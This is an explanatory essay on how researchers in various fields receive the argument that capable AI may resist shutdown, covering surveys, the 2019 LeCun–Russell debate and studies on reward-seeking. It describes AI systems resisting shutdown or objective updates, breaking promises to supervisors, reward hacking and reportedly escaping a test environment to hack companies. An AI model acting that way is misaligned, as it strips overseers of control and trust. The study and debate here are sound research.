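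One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%, and alignment and control at 4.0%.

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that extinction doesn't preoccupy researchers, but adds that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control. The categories are narrow. An answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" went into a separate category (1.0%), and worries about superintelligent or sentient systems went into another (2.0%). The four categories add up to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use.

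One can also merge the categories about how people use AI, though. Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Merging categories makes the worry about losing control look less marginal, but what people will do with AI is still a much more common concern.

Answers varied with beliefs about AGI, which is probably the most useful finding for a presenter. Of the respondents, 51% thought AGI was inevitable and 24% thought it wasn't. In the first group, 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% in the second. A listener in the second group may well hear a talk about machines that resist shutdown as an example of the hype that worries them.

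### Five per cent: the AI Impacts survey

The 5% comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, the researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random.

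| What respondents put a probability on | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The question in the second row is the closest to the shutdown argument. It is about extinction caused by losing control of AI, which can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way at all. Yet the people who got this narrower question gave higher estimates. The difference between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Naming a mechanism apparently makes the outcome easier to imagine and so raises the estimate.

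Other evidence suggests that these estimates depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. In their own survey, the forecast for a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but the forecast for every *occupation* was 2116.

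Respondents to the survey also read a summary of Russell's version of the utility-function argument and judged the problem it describes. A majority (54%) called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

A separate question about AI in 2043 suggests that the resistance is to the idea of AI seeking power. In the responses, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of eleven traits with a median below an even chance. Seeking power differs from avoiding shutdown, but instrumental convergence is the usual argument for expecting both.

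### The dispute over the 5%

*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reports several researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main AI association, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and noted that some required respondents to assume that machines better than people at every task will exist. Tim van Erven regretted taking part because the survey's questions about extinction gave no mechanism. Margaret Mitchell suspected that such surveys attract junior people who get less email. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as an existential threat.

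Katja Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have left in protest. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, who are unlikely to have joined the survey because they feared AI.

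I find this fairly convincing about who answered, though it leaves Mitchell with a point.

 People with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to respond, and people in industry 61%.

The objections to the questions are harder to answer. Dietterich's has limited force, since respondents weren't told to assume anything in the three extinction questions, and a fourth question in which they were also had a median of 5%. Van Erven's is stronger, because respondents can't be working from a settled estimate if naming a mechanism can double the median for a narrower outcome. Grace accepts that the forecasts are inconsistent, and that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. She still thinks the questions were worth asking, because people often said that nobody working in AI was worried, and the answers show that this is false.

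A presenter can therefore use the 5% to show that concern is common among researchers, but not to measure the risk. One other figure from the paper is best avoided. An appendix table shows 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, which contradicts the next table, where the same group's median is 5%.

### Why both results can hold

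The median probability people give to extinction and the share who name it as their greatest worry can't be worked out from each other. For example, if everyone in a group gives extinction a 5% chance and serious harm from misinformation a 90% chance, the median for extinction is 5%. Nobody will name extinction as their greatest worry if they all worry most about whatever is most likely, but everyone may name it if they also weigh the size of the harm.

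The AI Impacts data contain both patterns. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, false information ranked first, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme". The two surveys therefore largely agree about what worries researchers most. It is a misreading to cite the UCL survey as showing that only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction, or the AI Impacts survey as showing that extinction is their main fear.

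A newer study found a similar gap within a single panel. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds, with a chance to read each other's reasons and revise. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the experts picked their top three concerns, but twentieth by expected severity. (They rated severity only for risks in their own area, which may explain some of the gap.)

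The panel gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards, and 9% with practical ones. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction, and the panel wasn't a random sample of researchers, so the 17% doesn't show that concern has tripled from the 5%. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2024, but Grace's reply still listed the results as "coming soon".

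### The 2026 employee letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list kept by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist.

The open letter's signatories see a real risk that AI development "accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", according to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing that development. They don't ask for a pause, and they disagree among themselves, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points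 out.

The letter can't be compared directly with the earlier surveys because it is a petition, and we don't know how many employees saw it and decided not to sign. A signature also doesn't mean that someone accepts the shutdown argument. The letter gives speed as the reason for losing control, and a researcher who worries only about criminals using AI could sign it to gain more time.

Still, the letter is a good reason not to rely on attitudes recorded in 2023 and 2024. A week before it appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Researchers who said in 2024 that we can always turn AI off might answer differently now.

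### Asking the audience directly

Since none of these surveys can tell a presenter what one particular audience thinks today, it makes sense to ask. A few questions are enough, and their order matters:

- What worries you most about AI, if anything?
- Do you expect AI that can do almost any job a person can do, and if so, roughly when?
- Suppose a capable system is pursuing a goal and learns that people plan to switch it off. Would it have a reason to prevent that?
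- If it tried, could people still switch it off?
- What makes you think so?

The open question comes first because any mention of shutdown or extinction will influence the answer. The third and fourth questions separate the incentive from the ability to act on it, which Field's off-switch statement combines. None of the questions uses a term such as "instrumental convergence", so people who know the idea by another name can still answer.

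Low response rates are a problem here too. Suppose 15 people in an audience of 40 reply to an emailed survey, and six of them say that people could always switch the system off. That is 40% of the replies, but the share of the whole audience could be anywhere from 15% to 78%, depending on what the 25 who didn't reply think. Handing out an anonymous paper survey at the start of the session will usually reach many of those 25.

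## Stating the argument in the terms of the listener's field

An audience may accept every premise of the shutdown argument and still reject the sentence "the AI maximises a utility function", because the words mean different things in different fields. According to *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), computer scientists, psychologists, biologists and economists all use "reward" for a number that measures the immediate worth of a situation, such as the cost of a solar panel or the fitness benefit of a trait. They disagree about whether that number trains a system, describes its choices, or is something the system is trying to get.

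### Reinforcement learning

The argument needs the least translation for reinforcement learning researchers. "Off" becomes a state in the MDP that the agent can't leave and where it earns no more reward. If the agent can expect more reward by staying on, the best policy avoids that state. There is also a proof that this is common. Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that in many environments the optimal policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards states that are valuable under a wide range of rewards, as reported in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022).

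Reinforcement learning researchers also know the problem of incomplete objectives. They call it reward hacking, which happens when an agent collects reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) warns that optimising a learned stand-in for the true reward could encourage an agent to seek power or overlook side effects. When Çağatan and Zhao trained language models directly on the visible reward in their gridworlds, that reward reliably rose, but the hidden safety score didn't improve and sometimes fell.

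This version keeps the arithmetic of the coffee robot, but a presenter shouldn't treat reward and utility as the same thing. Adding a constant to the utility of every outcome changes none of an agent's choices, but adding one to the reward for every step can reverse them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes with a reward of 1 for reaching an object and −0.1 for every other step. An agent 15 steps away would get a total reward of 1 − 14 × 0.1 = −0.4 for the walk (ignoring discounting). If switching it off ended the episode with no further reward, it would do better to be off. With 0.1 added to the reward for every step, it would do better to stay on, however far it had to walk. A specialist may well raise this, and the right response is to concede that the agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown only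 when staying on is worth more than being off.

The MDP version also describes the best possible policy. Deep learning researchers tend to object that training may produce a policy far from the best one.

### Deep learning

A deep learning researcher who hears "utility function" is more likely to think of a loss function. Nobody needs to compute the loss once training is over, and a chatbot isn't minimising it when it answers a question. If told that an error in the AI's utility function leads to disaster, the researcher may picture a badly chosen loss function, which usually just gives a worse model.

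In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) worked out a careful version of this objection for reinforcement learning. He argued that trained agents won't come to value reward above all else. He also argued that reward isn't a kind of utility, because it strengthens whatever computations led to it rather than indicating to the agent how good an outcome is.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the parts of its network that recognise rubbish and move towards it. Later the robot works out what the button does. It could seize the button and press it all day, but nothing in its training has strengthened the pursuit of button presses, so it has no obvious reason to. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", which makes the idea that a robot must crave reward sound much less natural.

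A common reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it will produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people who mainly pursue it. Also, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for agents that reach red objects just as strongly as for agents that get reward.

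Another reply is that some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that if human learning worked like that, it could make anyone a drug addict, however far away the drugs were. The proofs require more exploration than any real agent can safely do, since a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world, and said he hadn't yet analysed training that starts from a language model. This gap has turned out to be important because a language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have a habit of reasoning about them that training can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point, though he still doubts that ordinary training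 will produce a system that puts the reward signal first.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it turned out to need for its task.

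| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the 9% condition, the late version usually gave up the task to do what the grader supposedly wanted. That is close to Turner's test for a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. But a model can have other reasons to keep a promise, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in both conditions. Their definition also covers a model that pleases the grader to reach some further goal. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that this training made behaviour depend more on beliefs about the grader, but much weaker evidence that the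 model values reward for its own sake.

Reward hacking doesn't settle the question either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. The model might do this out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about reward.

Turner's essay is most useful to a presenter because it doesn't undermine the shutdown argument. A listener who cites it against a talk on shutdown has refuted a claim that the talk didn't need to make. Turner even relies on the same reasoning as the shutdown argument. He argues that a robot that cares about putting rubbish away would not press its reward button, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about and the rubbish would not get put away. By the same logic, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off. In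 a footnote, Turner quotes a colleague, Quintin Pope, who thinks the AI would probably want control of the button to protect its values.

### Learned goals that generalise badly

A sceptic can go further than Turner and say that trained networks have habits but no goals. Ngo and colleagues wrote largely for this sceptic. They complain that most earlier writing relied on abstract concepts, particularly from classical AI, without connecting them to modern machine learning. Their version of the argument has no utility function that someone could misspecify. They say a policy has a goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, and they worry that training instils the wrong goals.

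Ngo and colleagues take their example from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. An agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent competently kept collecting keys it had no use for. Ngo and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary failure in a new setting, where a system becomes clumsy. The distinction helps with deep learning researchers, who know that networks do badly on unfamiliar data and may assume that this is all the presenter means.

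Ngo and colleagues expect a policy to learn whatever goals went along with reward most consistently in training. Those goals may be wrong for three reasons: supervisors may repeatedly make the same mistakes, such as rewarding convincing answers over correct ones; the policy may fixate on the feedback itself; or something irrelevant may have accompanied reward, as the keys did. A coffee robot needs to survive only until the coffee arrives, but the goals that worry Ngo and colleagues extend over long periods and many situations, so they give a policy a much more lasting reason to avoid shutdown.

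They admit that it is an open question how far existing networks plan towards goals. They cite evidence that networks trained by model-free methods can learn to plan anyway, and they predict that planning will become more common because it is useful and developers will favour designs that support it. This prediction is reasonable, but a listener can fairly point out that it is not an established finding.

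Brown and Young tested a narrower point, whether agents behave consistently in new situations. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour, then put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. Training did not require these choices to be consistent. They then fitted a single score to each object for each agent. In pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and agents retrained on a second goal still favoured features of the first.

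So the agents had something like a stable ranking of objects, without anyone having designed it. But they were small image-processing networks in 8-by-8 mazes, and choosing between a cross and a diamond involves no reasoning about avoiding shutdown.

The restated argument has the same conclusion as the original, that a system may have a reason to avoid shutdown. It is less simple because it depends on claims about what training produces, and those claims could be false for a particular system.

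The wording of this work also changed as it moved between audiences. In the August 2022 forum post *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo wrote that AGIs "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals unless people take substantial action. In the preprint, they "could" learn goals that conflict with human interests. In the conference version, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) set out to examine "the technical difficulty of fine-tuning hypothetical AGI systems". Referring to fine-tuning translates the problem into terms machine learning researchers use, but changing "will likely" to "could" weakens the claim. Presenters who weaken a claim this way should do so deliberately.

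### Economics

Economists are comfortable with utility functions, but they don't suppose that anyone has one in their head. To many of them, "it maximises utility" means only that the AI's choices are consistent, and "an error in its utility function" sounds strange because they don't think preferences can be mistaken.

It helps to explain the argument in terms of contracts. A contract is incomplete when it leaves out situations that may arise, usually because nobody can foresee them all or describe them precisely. Instructions to an AI system are incomplete in the same way. If a contract pays a human courier only for speed, the courier will still slow down near a child because of conscience, reputation and the courts. When an AI system's instructions leave something out, its behavior depends on whatever training instilled.

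In contract terms, the shutdown argument is about early termination. A contractor who is paid only on completion loses out when the client cancels. The contractor is indifferent to cancellation only if the cancellation fee equals the value of continuing the job. The coffee robot's compensation for shutdown had to fall in a narrow range for the same reason.

In *Aligned with whom?*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish the direct alignment problem, whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from the social alignment problem, how it affects everyone else. The social problem involves externalities, the costs that a transaction imposes on outsiders. A delivery robot that shoves pedestrians aside but fully satisfies its owner has only the social problem. In the abstract of the working paper, Korinek and Balwit (2022) trace social alignment problems to conflicts between individual and group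 goals, which makes governance more important than better engineering.

If a presenter talks only about externalities, listeners will probably reply that the owner should be liable for the damage. That is a good answer for the robot that shoves pedestrians, but a poor one if the owner is also trying to stop the robot and can't.

The comparison with contracts also has a serious weakness. Economists usually start with a contractor who is known to want money and ask how to pay them. Nobody knows for certain what a trained network wants, if it wants anything, or whether it would respond to a payment.

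### Safety engineering

Safety engineers think about hazards, their causes, and the barriers that stop them. They rarely use utility functions. In their terms, the shutdown problem is the hazard of a controller that acts to defeat its own shutoff.

This matters because redundancy works best when failures are independent. Suppose each of two shutoffs fails once in every 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. Now suppose that in one case out of 100, the controller finds a trick that works on both. The pair then fails at least once in 100, or at least a hundred times as often, and a third shutoff with the same weakness does not help in those cases. Engineers already look for common causes of failure, such as a flood that disables both pumps, but they are not used to a system that searches for one.

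Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between harms caused by incompetence, where a system is bad at its task, and harms caused by misdirected competence, where it is good at the wrong task. Most of an engineer's experience with faulty components concerns the first kind, which better components help prevent, but a more capable controller may make the second kind worse.

The restatement focuses on what happens when someone tries to switch the system off, and it doesn't require a theory of rationality. But it doesn't explain why the controller would interfere, so a presenter still has to say what goal the controller is pursuing. An engineer will also want to know how often this failure occurs, and nobody has a credible estimate for future systems.

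### Psychology and neuroscience

Animals evolved a survival drive because ancestors that lacked it left fewer descendants. A psychologist may therefore take "the AI will want to survive" as a projection of animal biology onto a machine, and Omohundro's word "drives" makes that reading more likely. It is safer to talk about means and ends, as Bostrom did with his tax return.

Neuroscientists have their own version of Turner's problem. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on anything that plays the role of reward in people. It should be simple enough to correspond to innate signals that drive learning, but it should also be what a person is ultimately trying to achieve. A presenter can ask neuroscientists which of the two they mean by "reward" before discussing machines.

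Human behavior is also good everyday evidence that a learner can carry a goal into situations its training never included. Ngo and colleagues note that people evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and now seek it from strangers across the world through social media.

The comparison is loose, though. Evolution shaped genomes over many generations, and a brain learns within one lifetime. Training a network only partly resembles either process, so a presenter who switches between them will fail to persuade a specialist. Animal drives also involve feelings and bodily needs, which the shutdown argument doesn't require.

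### Do capable agents have to maximise utility?

Economists and philosophers may reject the word "maximises" even after a careful translation. Omohundro claimed that an agent must fit a utility function or lose things for nothing, and writers on AI safety often call the results behind this claim "coherence theorems". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that these theorems establish too little to be worrying, while Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, argued that no such theorems exist.

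*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The first premise is easy to show, though it sounds wrong. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, one can take whatever an agent did and invent a utility function that ranks that history above every other. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that ranks its exact pattern of twitches highest. We therefore can't tell whether a robot will guard its off switch just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

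The commenter thinks Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah, and defends the weaker claim in her title, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. This claim is plausible for a system that already pursues certain outcomes inconsistently, since it would get more of them by becoming more consistent, but it doesn't explain where the first goals come from.

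In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems that people cite. In the best known of these, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Claims about losing money or being exploited are not part of the theorem. They come from separate arguments with their own assumptions.

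Thornley focuses on the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. For most people it wouldn't, so they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and nobody with such a gap can be represented as maximising expected utility.

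The usual argument against gaps is that they cost you money:

1. You have the egg and a dollar, and someone offers you the album for both. You have no preference, so you may accept.
2. They then offer you the egg, without the dollar, for the album. Again you have no preference, so you may accept.
3. You now have the egg and are a dollar poorer.

But you didn't have to make both trades. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg with the dollar, you refuse the egg without it. Thornley shows that an agent following this policy can't lose out because of the gaps in its preferences and never has to act against its preferences, if it knows in advance which trades are coming, can think ahead, and has transitive strict preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C).

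Some readers replied that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is obviously a coherence theorem, and that the title depends on a narrow definition. They may be right about the label, but it still seems true that an agent can avoid pointless losses without having complete preferences, and so without maximising expected utility.

A presenter can drop the word "must" without weakening either argument much. The shutdown argument still holds if the chess robot merely prefers playing to not playing and can plan. The utility-function argument still holds if a system pushes hard towards some things people specified at the expense of others they didn't. Researchers can measure whether a given system's choices fit a consistent ranking, as Brown and Young did in their mazes, and a measurement is likely to persuade a machine learning audience more than a theorem would.

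### What "alignment" means to different researchers

Replacing "utility function" with "alignment" can make things worse, because people use "alignment" to mean different things. Jha and colleagues identify three ideals behind the word, which differ in what should be aligned and what it should be aligned with. These are task reliability (the system does what its developers or users want), social judiciousness (it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society) and takeover avoidance (it doesn't optimise for undesirable effects in the world). By their account, "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on takeover avoidance. Many people who work on language models now use it to mean task reliability, since the paper on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, used "aligned" that way.

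The same system can pass one test and fail another. Applying the three definitions to some examples gives roughly this:

| Meaning | A chatbot that makes up facts | A recommender that gets people hooked, as its developers intended | A model that does every task well but hides a plan to stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | misaligned | aligned | aligned, judging by its output |
| Social judiciousness | misaligned if it spreads misinformation | misaligned | depends on the effect on society |
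| Takeover avoidance | not the main concern | not the main concern | misaligned |

Jha and colleagues argue that the ideals can conflict in practice. Getting a model to invent fewer facts would count as progress for the first two. Someone worried about takeover may be less pleased, because the same work can make the model more capable without improving its aims. Training a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning may also improve what users see while teaching it to hide its intentions. Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers specify which system they want to align and with what. A presenter can do this in a sentence, or avoid the word "alignment" and talk about systems that resist being switched off.

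The second and third ideals roughly correspond to two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and reported that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. (Jha and colleagues describe this as a study of citations, but it measures who wrote papers together.)

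The separation is real but less complete than that suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the data, 51% had work matching keywords from both fields. The published percentages for safety authors (73.5%), ethics authors (68.2%) and all authors (83.1%) fit exactly if the calculation excluded every collaboration involving those mixed authors. Random pairing among the remaining authors would keep about half of collaborations within one community, so 83% is still high.

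Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few well-connected people hold the two communities together, with 1% of authors lying on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the structure of the co-authorship network. The distance between the communities is clearer from the path lengths. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

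A researcher in AI ethics may also object that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from harms that people are suffering now, often people who are already marginalised. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Restating the shutdown argument in the researcher's own terms won't answer it, because someone can accept every step of the shutdown argument and still hold this objection. If that is the disagreement, the presenter should discuss priorities instead of shutdown.

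### One paragraph for two audiences

Here is the argument in its traditional form:

> A capable AI maximises a utility function. If its designers get the function wrong, it will pursue the wrong outcome, and it will resist being switched off, because it can't maximise anything once it is off.

For deep learning researchers:

> Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, which may not be what the developers intended. An agent that learned to collect keys for opening boxes kept collecting them when it had more than it could use. If a far more capable model planned towards a goal like that over weeks or months, shutdown would interfere with the plan, so the model would have a reason to prevent it. We don't yet know how often training produces goals like that.

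For economists:

> Nobody can write down everything they want from an AI agent, so its instructions are an incomplete contract. Training fills the gaps, possibly with aims nobody chose. If the agent can achieve more of those aims by finishing the job than by letting its owner cancel it, it gains from making cancellation difficult. Making the owner liable doesn't remove that gain, because the owner already wants to cancel.

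## Answering the objection that engineers would build in safeguards

Even listeners who follow the argument in the terms of their own field may object that no competent engineer would build such a machine. The two most common objections to the shutdown argument in Gates's interviews were of this kind. The best-known public debate about it took place on Facebook in September 2019, in the comments under a link to an article.

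### The article and the toy model

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner for his work on deep learning, wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* for Scientific American with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it, so "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it". Orangutans, for example, are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador worried more about autonomous weapons and lost jobs.

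This is a good answer to the films, but the shutdown argument never relied on a survival instinct. Alex Turner, who later wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*, pointed out that even if evolution produces such an instinct, it doesn't follow that nothing else can.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the comments in full. A commenter named Elliot Olds complained that LeCun had never addressed the actual argument, and gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market. Russell then described his coffee robot as a toy Markov decision process in which the agent has a button that switches off the "human" who might switch it off. Under the best policy, the agent presses the button. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation that nobody could answer.

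He was right about the model, provided that the agent loses nothing by pressing the button. Most of the thread was about a separate question, which was how closely any real system resembles the model.

### LeCun's five replies

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked for a response to Russell. LeCun gave five:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its reason to stay on disappears, and you can turn it off.
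2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Only a rather incompetent designer would leave out a way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour turns up.
4. Physics limits every machine, and people can attack it. A virus is far less intelligent than you are and can still kill you.
5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win every time, given similar computing resources.

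LeCun compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, and replied, "Yes, but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" The safeguard terms are the strongest part of his objection. The arithmetic of the coffee robot example supports him, since a large enough penalty would keep the robot from disabling its off switch at any level of risk.

It is hard to specify what the penalty should apply to. Suppose the designers penalise disabling the switch, but the robot can protect itself equally well by locking the kitchen door behind it. Locking the door is still worth 0.99, so the robot still has a reason to prevent its owner from switching it off. Richard Mallah, another participant, said more generally that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right. The designers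 could instead penalise any outcome in which the owner can't stop the robot. That would cover the door, but they would have to define "can't stop" in terms that the robot can measure.

An AI system that plans also differs from a car in that it has a reason to get around its safeguards if it can better achieve its objective by continuing to run.

The same problem affects the mechanism for adding new terms later. A robot that values only coffee can expect to deliver less of it once someone gives it a second objective, so it has a reason to avoid the update as well as the off switch. Russell didn't say this. Bengio came closest, suggesting that future AI systems might "foil our attempts" to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful AI to set the objectives, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where one network produces images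 and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that learned judges tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator usually produces only one kind of output. This was probably the most useful technical exchange in the thread, because it concerned methods that machine learning researchers had tried.

LeCun was correct about the delivered coffee, and engineers can give systems short tasks that end. That doesn't help with Olds's stock trader, whose task never ends.

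The remaining replies, about physical attack and a second machine, concern who would win a fight, so someone can accept the shutdown argument and still rely on them. Russell called such solutions "frankly terrifying" and joked that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took him to mean that armed guardian robots could also have the wrong values. LeCun later said he was thinking of something like a police force with jurisdiction only over AI systems.

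### Zador's unlikely solution

Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the optimal solution. He argued that attacking people is risky for a robot that isn't omnipotent, because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, while an omnipotent robot has endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch. He later compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which works but isn't a natural or likely answer.

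He has a good case about violence. If attacking the owner carries a 30% chance that somebody destroys the robot, the attack is worth about 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.69, well below the 0.98 for fetching the coffee. But as Russell noticed, the force field still makes the robot a machine that nobody can switch off, which is the main danger in the shutdown argument, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Presenters who use the version with the dead owner draw the discussion toward violence, and they would do better with a robot that quietly locks a door.

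### Facebook's objective

Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher at IBM, accepted that aligning AI with human values is hard, but asked why anyone would build unaligned machines. Russell answered that people do so all the time, because the standard method is to fix an objective and optimise it, as social media companies did with clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell thought this proved his case, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people for hours every day. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because the company had noticed bad side effects and corrected them.

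The example supports each of them on a different claim. It shows that capable engineers can give a powerful system a bad objective, and that they can replace that objective, at least when the system has no means of resisting.

Russell added that the platform sits inside a corporation that maximises profit, so "we cannot switch it off". When LeCun said that an existential threat has to be designed as one, Russell offered fossil-fuel companies as a counterexample, since nobody set them up to endanger humanity. The example is a fair reply to a sweeping claim, but it's weaker as evidence about machines, because a corporation's resistance comes from its managers and lawyers, and LeCun had already said that such problems "have nothing to do with AI per se".

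LeCun then listed what he thought they agreed on: nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives, must do so when harm emerges, and should have an easy way to do it through ordinary interaction. He wrote that perhaps they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective is both bad and "un-modifiable". This is the clearest statement of their disagreement in the exchange, but it came so late that the thread ends without a reply from Russell.

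### What trained systems did in 2019

Another of LeCun's strong arguments, made fairly late, was that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained each system in advance to optimise an objective, he wrote, and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective", so it had no way to deviate spontaneously. For example, a network that labels photographs doesn't plan ways to label more of them. He acknowledged that some machines could invent new strategies for reaching an objective in games and simple simulations, but he knew of no good design for one that could do this in the real world.

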